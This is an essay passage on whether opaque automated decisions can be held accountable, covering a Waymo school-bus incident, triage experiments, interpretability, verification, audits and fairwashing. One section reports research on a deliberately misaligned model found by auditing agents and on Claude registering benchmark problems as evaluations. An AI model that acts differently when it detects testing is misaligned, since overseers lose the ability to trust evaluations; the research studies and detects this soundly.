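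The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went past, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Nobody crashed. Six vehicles had passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

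The bus's signals determined whether the car could lawfully move, so the agent's answer to a factual question also settled the legal one. Remote assistance officially consists of information or advice, and the car still did all the driving, but the violation resulted from a joint decision by the agent and the software. The software stopped the car correctly, decided to consult the agent and worded the question. The agent replied with a false fact, and the software acted on it, so the car moved unlawfully.

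It isn't clear how much control the agent had, even though the agent is the obvious person to blame. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The agent may have seen a poor image, answered in a hurry, or misunderstood what "active signals" meant. If Waymo's interface made the mistake likely, its designers share the responsibility. Waymo had recalled its software over the same kind of violation a month before the incident, so the company knew how much depended on the agent's answer.

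A single failure can't show how often remote assistants make things worse, and they probably also prevent mistakes that investigators never hear about. Still, the human-in-the-loop argument depends on the assumption that involving a person makes a decision more answerable to the law, and the car in Austin would have complied better with the law if it had stayed where it was without asking anyone.

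### Triage with an artificial partner

Van der Waa and colleagues studied how people share moral decisions with a machine when they are short of time. They built a simulated emergency unit in a pandemic, with too few beds for everyone and patients whose health declined while they waited. Seven health professionals in the Netherlands each assigned 16 patients per round to intensive care, an ordinary ward or treatment at home. They first worked alone and then with a software agent in three different team designs:

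- The agent gave advice, and the professional made every decision.
- The agent divided the patients, keeping the routine cases and passing the morally difficult ones to the professional, who could change the division.
- The agent triaged every patient by itself while the professional watched, with no power to intervene.

When the agent made decisions itself, it used a score based on the professional's own values, which the researchers had collected in a short questionnaire. Severe symptoms counted for 3 points, average symptoms for 2 and mild ones for 1. Age, profession, gender and family situation could each add or subtract 0.25 points if the professional wanted them to matter. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, and other patients with at least 1.5 went to the ward.

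The effect of these small adjustments is easy to underestimate. Take a professional who gives priority to people under 60, medical workers and parents, and ignores gender. A 45-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms scores

2 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.75

and gets an intensive care bed. A childless 70-year-old former teacher with severe symptoms scores

3 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.25

and goes to the ward. Three answers on a form, each of which might have seemed like a way to break ties, have put the less sick patient ahead of the sicker one. The professional gave those answers before seeing either patient. When two patients did tie for the last bed, the agent that shared the work passed both to the professional, whereas the fully autonomous agent gave the bed to whichever patient came first.

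The advice design should suit the human-in-the-loop argument best, but some professionals using it unknowingly gave up their own judgement in favour of laypeople's. The professionals reported adequate control, and all of them thought their decisions complied with the guidelines and their own values. Many also said that when the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, they took it as a sign to change their decision. They assumed the advice represented what doctors in general would do. As one put it, "all those other doctors probably know best." The advice actually came from ten people without medical expertise, whom the researchers had asked to assign care as if there were no shortage of beds.

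The agents offered explanations that could have exposed this kind of problem, such as which of a patient's characteristics had counted most. Hardly anyone used them during the task, although the professionals afterwards rated them as useful. One professional, watching the autonomous agent, said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Benzmüller and Lomfeld want machines that give reasons for what they do, but the experiment suggests that under time pressure those reasons may be more useful to someone who reviews the case later than to the person who is supposed to approve it.

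The professionals also felt less responsible for patients as the agent took over more of the work, and none of them felt that the questionnaire had given them control. The questionnaire determined who got a bed, but people who had filled it in still attributed the results to the agent. This poses a problem for attempts to secure meaningful human control by setting a machine's values in advance.

A study of seven people can reveal a way for shared decisions to go wrong, but it is too small to show how common the problem is. The same research group therefore ran a larger experiment, reported in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025). The group tested 21 people without medical training on similar designs. Participants first completed a round alone, then used the designs in random order. A medical expert judged which decisions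 followed the triage guidelines.

| Team design | Compliance with guidelines, compared with working alone | Moral burden, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent advises | higher | no clear difference |
| Person and agent divide the patients | higher, and the best of all | no clear difference |
| Agent triages everyone | no clear difference | lower |

Overall, only 54 percent of decisions complied with the guidelines, mainly because there were too few beds to follow them for every patient. The results in the table support keeping people involved, since teams in which the participant made or shared the decisions did better than either the participant or the agent alone. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* also supports this with simulated firefighting experiments, in which 72 participants trusted the agent's morals more, and had more meaningful control, when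 the agent was less autonomous.

Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the triage designs, even though they had no way to intervene when the agent triaged everyone. The experiment was small and could have missed a real difference, but a hospital that relied on asking staff whether they felt in control might learn little about how much control they had. The values that participants had stated beforehand didn't match the triage decisions in any design, including the one in which the agent had those values built in. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their questionnaire was a bad way to find out what people value. If so, the agent was applying preferences that its human partner might not have held.

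People may also fail to correct a machine that treats patients unfairly. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a student thesis that used the same kind of triage task, participants advised by a biased agent did not compensate for its bias. The agents gave no explanations, so better information might have helped, at least for people who had time to read it.

Defenders of the human-in-the-loop argument can reply that all these failures have ordinary causes, which can be addressed by giving the doctor more time, showing the remote agent a better picture, and telling people where the advice comes from. The results for shared triage suggest that such improvements are worth making. But defenders who reply this way concede that a person's approval doesn't establish who decided. That depends on whether the person had the knowledge, time and power to change the outcome, which somebody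 has to check for each system. Where people lack them, as with the professionals who deferred to laypeople's advice, the machine's output settles the moral question, and Benzmüller and Lomfeld's first premise holds even though a person signed off. The premise fails for the individual case when people have all three and use them, as the Utah reviewers seem to have done in the first phase.

### Machines that decide as a particular person would

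In the Moment, a programme of the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), explores whether people can reasonably delegate decisions entirely to a machine that has learned to decide as a trusted expert would. It concentrates on choices for which experts disagree and there is no single right answer, starting with battlefield triage. DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals the decisions of a human, an ordinary algorithm and an algorithm aligned with human decision-makers, without revealing which was which, and to ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

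The researchers first had to describe how people differ. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) used written triage scenarios whose answer choices reflect a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion. The evaluators of In the Moment later used four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The attributes measure how much priority a medic gives to patients who were not to blame for the situation, to patients from the medic's own unit, to the medic's own safety, and to searching for more casualties over treating those already present.

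Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how one contractor matches a machine to such a profile. A language model rates how strongly each available action expresses an attribute, and a simple calculation picks the action whose rating is closest to the target. Suppose a medic scores 0.2 out of 1 for favouring the medic's own unit. The model rates treating a comrade first at 0.9 and treating a more badly injured stranger first at 0.1. These ratings are 0.7 and 0.1 away from the medic's score, so the machine treats the stranger first. For a medic who scores 0.8, with the same casualties and wounds, the distances are 0.1 and 0.7, so the machine treats the comrade first.

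McVay and colleagues assessed the attributes of 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics, then showed them decisions by machines that were closely aligned with them, badly misaligned or not adjusted to anyone. Participants tended to trust a machine more if its decisions were closer to their own. The relationship was reliable but weak, with correlations of 0.22 for a single attribute and 0.23 for several together, so alignment accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

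The results for delegation look much stronger. Participants preferred the aligned machine to the unadjusted one in 85 percent of choices, which matches Kitware's stated target for the programme's second phase. But they had to pick one of the two machines, so the 85 percent doesn't measure how many would have handed over the triage if they could have done it themselves. That matters because the goal of the second phase, which began in April 2025 and adds cybersecurity, is delegation with the human "off the loop".

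Whether it is sensible to delegate a decision to a machine also depends on more than how similar the machine is to the person delegating. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that people should weigh a machine's values together with its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. For example, a machine that shares a medic's priorities exactly but misjudges which wounds are fatal will still let patients die who could have been saved.

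Even a perfect match between a machine's preferences and a medic's would not guarantee that the machine's decisions were lawful. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. A machine aligned with a medic who strongly favours the medic's own unit would reproduce a preference that the Convention rules out, and the medic might trust it more as a result. A wounded soldier who had to wait could object that the order of treatment was unlawful, and the objection would hold even if the medic would have chosen the same order.

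## Opacity and inspection

A wounded soldier who objects to how a machine ranked patients for treatment has to find out, or have someone else find out, what the ranking was based on. Benzmüller and Lomfeld's second premise is that people usually can't do this with modern learned systems. They also hold that transparency alone would not make these systems accountable.

A decision process is opaque if the people concerned cannot find out the reasons for its decisions. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity: a company or government may conceal how the system works, the user may lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or the mathematics may not match the way people reason. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) describes the same three causes in medicine.

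Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application because a program gave her a low score. If the program uses a simple formula that the bank keeps secret, the bank can solve the problem by disclosing the formula to her or to an inspector who promises confidentiality. If the bank has published the formula as code she can't read, she needs a plain-language version or an expert to help her. If the program is a large neural network, she won't learn why she was rejected even if the bank publishes every weight and hires the best expert to help her. A simpler model, better tools for reading the network, or tests of how it behaves might help in that case.

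When a system is secret, outsiders often can't tell whether it is also complicated. In its recall report on the school buses, for example, Waymo did not specify whether the faulty priority was a written rule. If it was, disclosing a few lines might have been enough to explain the fault.

Systems other than neural networks can also be too complex to follow. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) note that even programs with hundreds of simple rules can be very hard to inspect, particularly when they combine the rules' results using probabilities. They add that large teams write commercial software over several years, and staff turnover may leave nobody who understands the whole of it. Good records would help with that, but they wouldn't make a neural network's weights readable.

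### From opacity to a lack of accountability

The argument that opaque systems cannot be accountable has three steps and a conclusion:

1. People can hold a decision to account only if they can check whether its grounds were acceptable.
2. They can check the grounds only if they can find out what process produced the decision.
3. Nobody can find this out for a large learned system.
4. So nobody can hold such a system's decisions to account.

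In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords considered it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks.

Benzmüller and Lomfeld reject the second step because they think people can check a machine's reasons against public norms without knowing the process behind those reasons. Others dispute different parts of the argument, saying that good results can substitute for acceptable grounds, that engineers could avoid opaque systems, or that researchers are learning to interpret them.

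### Whether human minds are any clearer

Zerilli and colleagues also reject the second step, because it would rule out human decision-makers too. They quote a researcher who says much of a human credit decision depends on the first few seconds and on how much the officer likes the applicant, so a well-groomed applicant does better than an unshaven one. The officer won't write this in the file and may not be aware of it. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards, yet customers and courts generally accept the reasons decision-makers give.

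Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three levels of description to say what kind of explanation people do owe each other. At the physical level, the car at the crossing stops because of currents in its circuits. At the design level, it stops because the camera feeds a network whose output passed a braking threshold. At the intentional level, which treats the car as if it had beliefs and aims, it stops because it thought the woman was about to cross. People justify their actions at the intentional level. Someone who asks a friend why she stayed at home on Saturday doesn't want an account of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that machines should give intentional explanations too, and that stricter demands could keep deep learning out of medicine, law and finance, where it might do the most good.

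Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018 and killed 189 people. An automatic system for adjusting the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. At the intentional level, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and acted to correct this. That explanation doesn't help anyone prevent the next crash, because the fault was a design that let a single bad sensor cause a disaster. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can examine and change a machine's design much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, and that this control makes people more responsible for what machines do. It is almost impossible to check in advance whether a person will obey the rules, so Luckcuck thinks it would be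 a waste not to check machines that allow it.

The Boeing example shows why a design explanation is worth having, but such an explanation is not always available. Investigators could describe that system's dependence on one sensor in a sentence. Engineers can see every number in a large neural network and still be unable to say which feature of its design caused a particular mistake.

Hill's reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* is better because it doesn't depend on machines being easier to read. Hill grants that human minds may be just as opaque, but argues that their opacity is stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe, since human minds developed slowly and in similar conditions, and people have long experience of how they go wrong. Learned systems change quickly, come from very different data and may fail in ways that nobody has seen before. Human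 prejudice, for example, is bad but fairly predictable, whereas a learned system might discriminate in a new way that is harder to detect. Luckcuck gives a reason to take this seriously by pointing out that a neural network may classify two images differently even though they look identical to a person. An examiner who has watched a learner driver stop at one red light can assume that the learner will recognise a slightly dirtier one, but can't assume the same of a network.

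The school-bus violations, which Waymo traced to a single software release, support Hill's point about stability, because human drivers do not all develop a new fault in the same month. But the fleet was also more uniform than any group of people, because thousands of cars ran the same software. An inspector who tests one car therefore learns a lot about the others, at least until the next release. Hill's argument would also weaken as experience accumulated, and Hill accepts that there might be no relevant difference if opaque machines were as stable and predictable as people.

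The objection that human reasoning is opaque too therefore counts against the House of Lords' demand for a full explanation, since no judge could give one, but it doesn't show that machines need no more inspection than people. This matters for Benzmüller and Lomfeld's argument, which relies on the same comparison with human intuition. When a person gives an acceptable reason, others have some idea of what that person will do next, because they have dealt with human minds all their lives. They can't predict a machine's behavior in this way when it gives the same reason, which also may not be its real one.

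### Tested accuracy in medicine

Medicine offers a different objection to the first step. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. These treatments were justified by evidence that they helped patients. The philosopher Alex John London argues that diagnostic software should meet the same standard. Choosing a readable program over a more accurate one means missing more disease, and unless some other benefit makes up for it, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" (London, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues). The public may partly agree. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury study in which participants were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in health care than elsewhere.

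Hatherley and colleagues reply that a diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. An invented example shows how this could reverse the comparison. Out of 1,000 patients with a disease, an opaque program detects 950 and a readable one detects 900. Doctors act on 80 percent of the opaque program's warnings, because they can't see what those are based on, and on 95 percent of the readable program's:

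950 × 0.80 = 760 patients treated

900 × 0.95 = 855 patients treated

The less accurate program gets 95 more people treated, though with other figures the opaque program would do better. London could also answer that the example supports measuring how patients fare instead of how accurate the software is. He does want trials that do this before hospitals adopt a system, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

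A harder case for London is a study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. This matched the records, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatic patients. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct how asthma affected the rating.

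London responds that the network was right about the risk under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. That's fair, but testing accuracy on past records would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records had benefited from intensive care. A trial could have revealed it, but only by sending some asthmatic patients home. Reading the model did not require that risk.

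Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against opaque programs that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. That distinction is relevant to the Utah prescription pilot, in which a doctor now reviews every renewal but would later review only a sample.

London's argument is also more limited for moral and legal decisions than for diagnosis, because accuracy can be measured only against a fact. A biopsy can settle whether a patient has a disease, but when two patients need the last intensive care bed, no later test can show who should have had it. A program can accurately predict their chances of survival, but whether survival should decide the matter, and how much a patient's children should count, are questions about norms. When people disagree about which results to aim for, evidence about results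 can't replace the reasons for a decision.

### Replacing opaque models with readable ones

The argument's third step assumes that the system is a large learned one, but often it doesn't have to be. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy always requires giving up readability. When the data consist of meaningful items, such as age, income or number of previous arrests, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. According to Rudin, a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts this as well as COMPAS does.

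The simple model has practical advantages too. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, the chance that a form contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73,

or nearly three in four. With two items, it would be about 2 percent. Some of these errors have affected bail decisions. COMPAS also takes no account of how serious the current offence is. Judges are supposed to add this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it's missing, whereas anyone who read a three-rule model would notice at once.

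Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Interpretable models improved the predictions more, because the researchers could find and correct errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced.

Zerilli and colleagues take the more common view that deep networks tend to outperform readable methods. They and Rudin can both be right, about different tasks. Rudin's strongest evidence concerns tables of meaningful facts, whereas the individual numbers in a camera image mean little on their own. She thinks designers can build some readability into image systems without losing accuracy, but that falls well short of a driving system that someone could read from start to finish. Among Benzmüller and Lomfeld's examples,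 opacity is therefore much harder to avoid in driving than in credit scoring or estimating risk in court. In those two cases, the second premise often describes a choice that somebody made and could reverse. Rudin thinks this choice persists partly because companies can charge for a secret model and would struggle to sell three rules.

### What researchers can read in a large network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a neural network do. Researchers have had clear successes with small tasks, such as completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer "Mary" through a chain of components in GPT-2, a small language model. Some components detect that "John" has appeared twice, others reduce the weight given to the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name into the output. To confirm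 that a component matters, researchers can replace its numbers with those from a different sentence and see whether the answer changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this technique gives strong causal evidence but requires a lot of computation, while faster methods are more approximate.

Such results don't yet extend to the systems that make important decisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* also notes that most detailed analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and software agents that act over many steps are harder to explain. Driving a car in traffic is also very different from filling in one blank in a fixed sentence.

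A newer method, introduced in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives up some of this precision to cover much larger models. It produces English descriptions of activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes between its input and its output. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so a description that leaves out too much tends to score badly.

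The researchers tested this on a deliberately misaligned model, one trained to behave in ways its users would not want. Automated auditing agents had to find out what was wrong with it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with the new tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that on 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark, the decoded text indicated that Anthropic's model Claude was registering the problem as an evaluation.

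An investigator could use the descriptions as leads, but not as proof. They can contain false claims, and they vary with the layer of the network that the researcher examines, so a finding needs support from another method. The training rewards descriptions from which the numbers can be rebuilt, and doesn't directly check whether each statement is true.

The third step of the argument, that nobody can find out what process produced a decision, is therefore too strong as a general claim, because researchers can find out parts of the process, sometimes important ones. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still see a gap between what models can do and anyone's understanding of how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Benzmüller and Lomfeld's second premise holds for large networks.

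Their other claim, that reading a network doesn't repair it, needs some qualification. Barez and colleagues survey methods that change a model by editing what it has stored or adjusting its activations to steer its behaviour. If these work, an engineer who finds a fault may be able to correct it without retraining the whole network. But Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the crucial failures that ordinary testing handles badly. Even if a repair were complete, reading the weights could not settle whether the repaired behaviour was right.

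### What an outsider can examine

A system is inspectable if an outsider can examine and test its rules, records or reasoning. Some parts of a system may be inspectable when others are not, so inspection can begin before anyone can read the whole network. An outsider may be able to examine rules and code, proofs about behaviour, records of events, or responses to test cases.

**Rules and code.** Reading a program can show that it contains a certain rule or threshold. An inspector who found the delay weight in the earlier delivery-van example could work out how many days of waiting counted as much as a collision, but would miss whatever the system had learned. As Barez and colleagues point out, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so the code that trains a driving network may contain nothing about school buses. Even readable rules can interact in ways that are hard to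 foresee.

**Proofs about behaviour.** Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a program always has some stated property. One form of it, model checking, goes through every state that the program can reach. Take an invented component that decides whether a stopped car may move. It receives three yes-or-no facts: whether a school bus is showing its signals, whether the car is blocking a priority vehicle, and whether the path is clear. It has two rules and applies the first that fits:

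- If the car is blocking a priority vehicle and the path is clear, move.
- If a school bus is showing its signals, stay stopped.

The checker tests whether the car ever moves while the signals are showing. It tries all 2³ = 8 combinations of the three facts and finds a violation when all three are true, because the rule about blocking comes first. A tester might never have thought to try that combination. If the engineer swaps the rules, all eight combinations pass. But each further fact doubles the number of combinations, so thirty facts produce more than a billion.

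Luckcuck describes how researchers checked the software controlling a pilotless aircraft, a symbolic agent with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They translated the British Rules of the Air, which set requirements for human pilots, into logic, then used a model checker on the program itself to show that the agent's decisions met those requirements. Other researchers have verified that an agent picks the least bad option when every option is unethical. For problems with infinitely many states, such as keeping a rover at a distance from moving obstacles, researchers can use theorem proving, which derives the required property from a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings. For the rover, the proof software found 85 percent of the proof steps automatically.

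All these proofs depend on their assumptions. The aircraft proof assumes that the sensors are correct and that somebody translated the rules faithfully. If a remote assistant wrongly tells the invented car that the bus has no active signals, as happened in Austin, the component receives "no" and the car moves. The car then breaks the law even though the proof is still valid. Luckcuck calls this difference between the model and the world the "reality gap". Checks made while the system runs can catch some of these mismatches.

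An investigator needs a record to find out what happened on a particular day. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. Luckcuck describes it as a device that records a system's sensor input and internal state so that people can check its decisions after a failure. In the Austin case, without a record of the car's question and the assistant's answer, the incident would have looked like another case of software ignoring a school bus.

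If the company has kept the same version of the software, engineers can also replay the input from the recorder, change one detail, and see whether the car still moves. No investigator can do this with a human driver. But the recorder captures only what its designers chose to store, and if the internal state is a list of activations, it is still opaque once recorded. And a record of one failure can't show how often similar failures occur.

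**Responses to test cases.** Testing works on any system that an outsider can supply with inputs, however complex it is inside. It is most informative when the tester changes one thing at a time. To find out whether a risk program uses race, a tester could submit the same record twice with only the race changed. The news organisation ProPublica, which accused COMPAS of racial bias, had only scores that the program had already produced. It fitted a simple model to them, and the model depended on race. Rudin objects that this doesn't show that COMPAS does so. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a program that used only those two could produce a similar pattern. (Such a program might still be unfair, but for a different reason.)

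Rare failures are also hard to detect without a great many tests. Suppose a car passes 300 independent and realistic school-bus tests without a mistake. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing this, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A tester could therefore rule out rates much above 1 percent, but a fleet with a 1 percent failure rate that met 10,000 stopped buses a year would still commit about 100 violations. A system might also behave differently under test. The finding about Claude and the coding benchmark shows that testers can't assume a model treats a test like ordinary use, though it doesn't show that Claude behaved differently under test.

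### Ethics-based audits

Inspectors have good reason to combine different kinds of evidence, since each misses something that another can supply. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) define an ethics-based audit as a structured process for assessing whether the past or present behaviour of an entity, such as a person, a department or a piece of software, is consistent with relevant principles or norms. They recommend combining functionality audits, which examine the rationale behind decisions, with code audits, which examine the program, and impact audits, which examine the effects of its outputs.

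They also take up Lauer's 2020 warning about the "fallacy of the broken part", the habit of looking for one faulty component after something goes wrong. Most serious accidents with automated systems come from mistakes in what people asked the software to do, not from coding errors. An audit of the code alone could miss these mistakes. It would also miss doctors at a hospital approving whatever appears on the screen, which an auditor could detect by planting wrong recommendations.

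An audit can show only that a system meets the standard the auditor applies. Mökander and colleagues allow organisations to write their own principles, though they recognise that a company may pick principles that justify what it already does. They also allow an organisation to audit itself for internal purposes, but consider it essential that auditors be independent of the people they audit.

Reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 loan applicants from one group would repay, and 60 of 100 from another. A lender that approved exactly those who would repay would treat reliable borrowers in both groups alike, but approve the two groups at different rates. To make the rates equal, it would have to reject people who would repay or lend to people who would not. An auditor can measure both kinds of equality, but whether the lender passes depends on which one the lender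 or the law has chosen.

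## Explanation, justification and rationalisation

An audit can show that a lender's decisions meet a chosen standard overall, but a rejected applicant wants to know about her own case. Suppose a neural network rejects a woman's loan application. The bank has a published rule against lending to anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40 percent of income, and hers come to 46 percent. But the network rejected her because of her postcode and gave no weight to her debts. An engineer can confirm this by changing one detail at a time and running the application again. The network approves her with a different postcode but still rejects her with no debts.

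If a bank's neural network rejects a woman's loan application because of her postcode, the bank may still have a rule that forbids the loan because of her debts. An explanation is an account of what caused a decision, which here was her postcode. A justification is an account of why a decision was right or permitted under stated norms. The bank's rule gives it a good justification, which anyone can check against the rule and her bank statements, and which would be just as sound if the network had rejected her at random. A rationalisation presents a justification as the explanation when something else caused the decision. The bank would be giving her a rationalisation if it told her "we rejected you because of your debts".

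The bank could avoid the falsehood by telling her only that its rules did not allow the loan. Most applicants would take this to mean the same as a statement about what caused the rejection. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons match what produced the decision, so only the statement about the cause can be unfaithful. The fourth premise of the "Reasonable Machines" argument is that reasons found after a decision can provide accountability. If that is right, the bank can answer for the rejection by pointing to its rule, whatever happened inside the network.

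### Acting first and finding reasons afterwards

Benzmüller and Lomfeld base this premise on a view of human judgement that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt set out in 2001. Haidt argued that people usually reach moral judgements by quick intuition and then look for reasons to support them, much as a lawyer does for a client. In one of his examples, a brother and sister secretly sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Most people who hear the story immediately condemn the pair. When asked why, they mention risks that the story has ruled out, and many keep their verdict after running out of reasons.

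Reasons still matter on this view, because people hold one another to them. Benzmüller and Lomfeld call this the social reasoning model. They think giving reasons keeps a moral or legal order coherent when its members have very different values, and that it may also gradually change people's intuitions. In a machine, the learned network would take the place of intuition, and a separate process would supply the reasons.

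Courts sometimes ignore motives in the way the model describes. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plain-clothes officers in Washington stopped a truck for traffic offences and found drugs. The defendants argued that the offences were only a pretext. The Supreme Court held that the officers' real motives did not make the stop unreasonable, because the driver had broken traffic law.

A year earlier, in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner*, the same court had ruled that a good reason discovered later did not excuse a bad motive. A newspaper dismissed a 62-year-old secretary, who sued for age discrimination. It then discovered that she had copied confidential documents, for which it would have dismissed her. The court held that the newspaper could still be liable because it had not known about the copying when it dismissed her, though the discovery limited what she could recover.

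These rulings fit together, because some norms regulate what people do and others regulate the grounds on which they do it. A car that drives through a crossing complies with the traffic code or breaks it regardless of what moved it. A ban on discrimination usually concerns grounds, and even in *Whren* the court left drivers free to object that the police had picked them out by race. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for the car at the crossing and doubtful for the loan. If the postcode stands in for ethnicity, the woman's complaint is precisely that the bank used it, and her debts do not answer that complaint. (Some discrimination law also looks at effects, which an auditor can measure without knowing the grounds of any one decision.)

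### Two ways to produce a justification

The manifesto's governor searches the encoded norms for a justification, which need not match the network's own grounds. Benzmüller and Lomfeld explicitly allow an alternative argument that justifies the same action, so the governor may cite the bank's debt rule without detecting that the network relied on the postcode.

In the other design, a second neural network writes the reasons, perhaps after training on legal and ethical cases. Benzmüller and Lomfeld hold that the network's hidden workings matter less if the reasons meet public standards, and there is a good argument for this view. A tax inspector can check a return without knowing how the taxpayer's software produced it, because the return lists the figures and the inspector knows the rules. Similarly, if a justification includes its facts, its norm and the step from one to the other, its origin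 does not affect whether it is sound.

A justification can give a good reason and still leave out a decisive fact. "The pedestrian has a red light" is a reason for the car to keep going, unless she is already in the road. A logical component will find that exception if it receives every fact the car has detected and has rules about people in the road. Training a network to write acceptable justifications does not specifically reward it for finding the exception, and the person who checks the text may not know that one applied.

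The logical search has a different weakness. It can block an action only if it finds no justification, and it will nearly always find one where the norms leave wide discretion. Banks, for example, have many lawful reasons to refuse a loan. If the woman pays off her debts and applies again, the network will reject her for her postcode again, and the search may now return "short credit history". She could address one lawful reason after another and never learn that the real one was her postcode. This is less of a problem in traffic law, which often requires a specific action, such as stopping for a school bus.

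### Fairwashing

A company could also deliberately look for respectable reasons. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that software can easily do this. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a learned model respects some ethical value.

They trained an opaque model on American census records to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. It gave the favourable prediction to men more often than to women, with a gap of 13 percentage points in the group whose complaints the company would have to answer. They then searched for short lists of readable rules that imitated the model but looked fairer. The search scored each list by

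(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

and preferred low scores. Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the model give different predictions, unfairness is the gap between men and women, β sets how much the gap counts, and λ penalises long lists.

In an invented example, two lists have equal length. The first disagrees with the model about 5 percent of people and has a gap of 12 points, while the second disagrees about 9 percent and has a gap of 6 points. If β is 0, only disagreement counts, so the more accurate first list wins. If β is 0.5, the first list scores 0.025 + 0.06 = 0.085 before the length penalty and the second scores 0.045 + 0.03 = 0.075, so the fairer-looking second list wins with the lower score.

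The best list that Aïvodji and colleagues found for the census data matched the model's predictions for 91 percent of people and had a gap of just under 6 points. The company could show an auditor that list and truthfully report that it matched nine in ten of the model's decisions. It could answer individuals even more easily. For every rejected woman whose case the researchers tested, the software at its strongest fairness setting found a rule list that gave the same result as the model and treated men and women with similar records equally. The method did less well on ProPublica's criminal records, where the best list cut the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8 but matched only 75 percent of the model's predictions.

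In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested whether a misleading explanation tailored to one group of people would still match a model's decisions about new people. Across four datasets, it did so roughly as well as for the original group. The explanations also carried over to other models, so a company could update its system and keep the same explanation. An auditor who only checks how often the explanation matches the decisions would therefore probably miss the deception.

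An auditor with access to all the decisions can still use the explanation against the company. If the model has a gap of 13 points and its supposed rules have a gap of 6, the other 7 points must come from the people for whom the rules and the model disagree. The auditor can list these exceptions and count how many are women whom the rules would have approved. A regulator could go further and require the company to apply its stated rules, which would overturn every exception. Benzmüller and Lomfeld's governor could serve this purpose, but it protects people only if somebody enforces the reasons across all cases, because a single applicant sees only one decision and one plausible reason for it.

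### The next decision, and who pays for a bad reason

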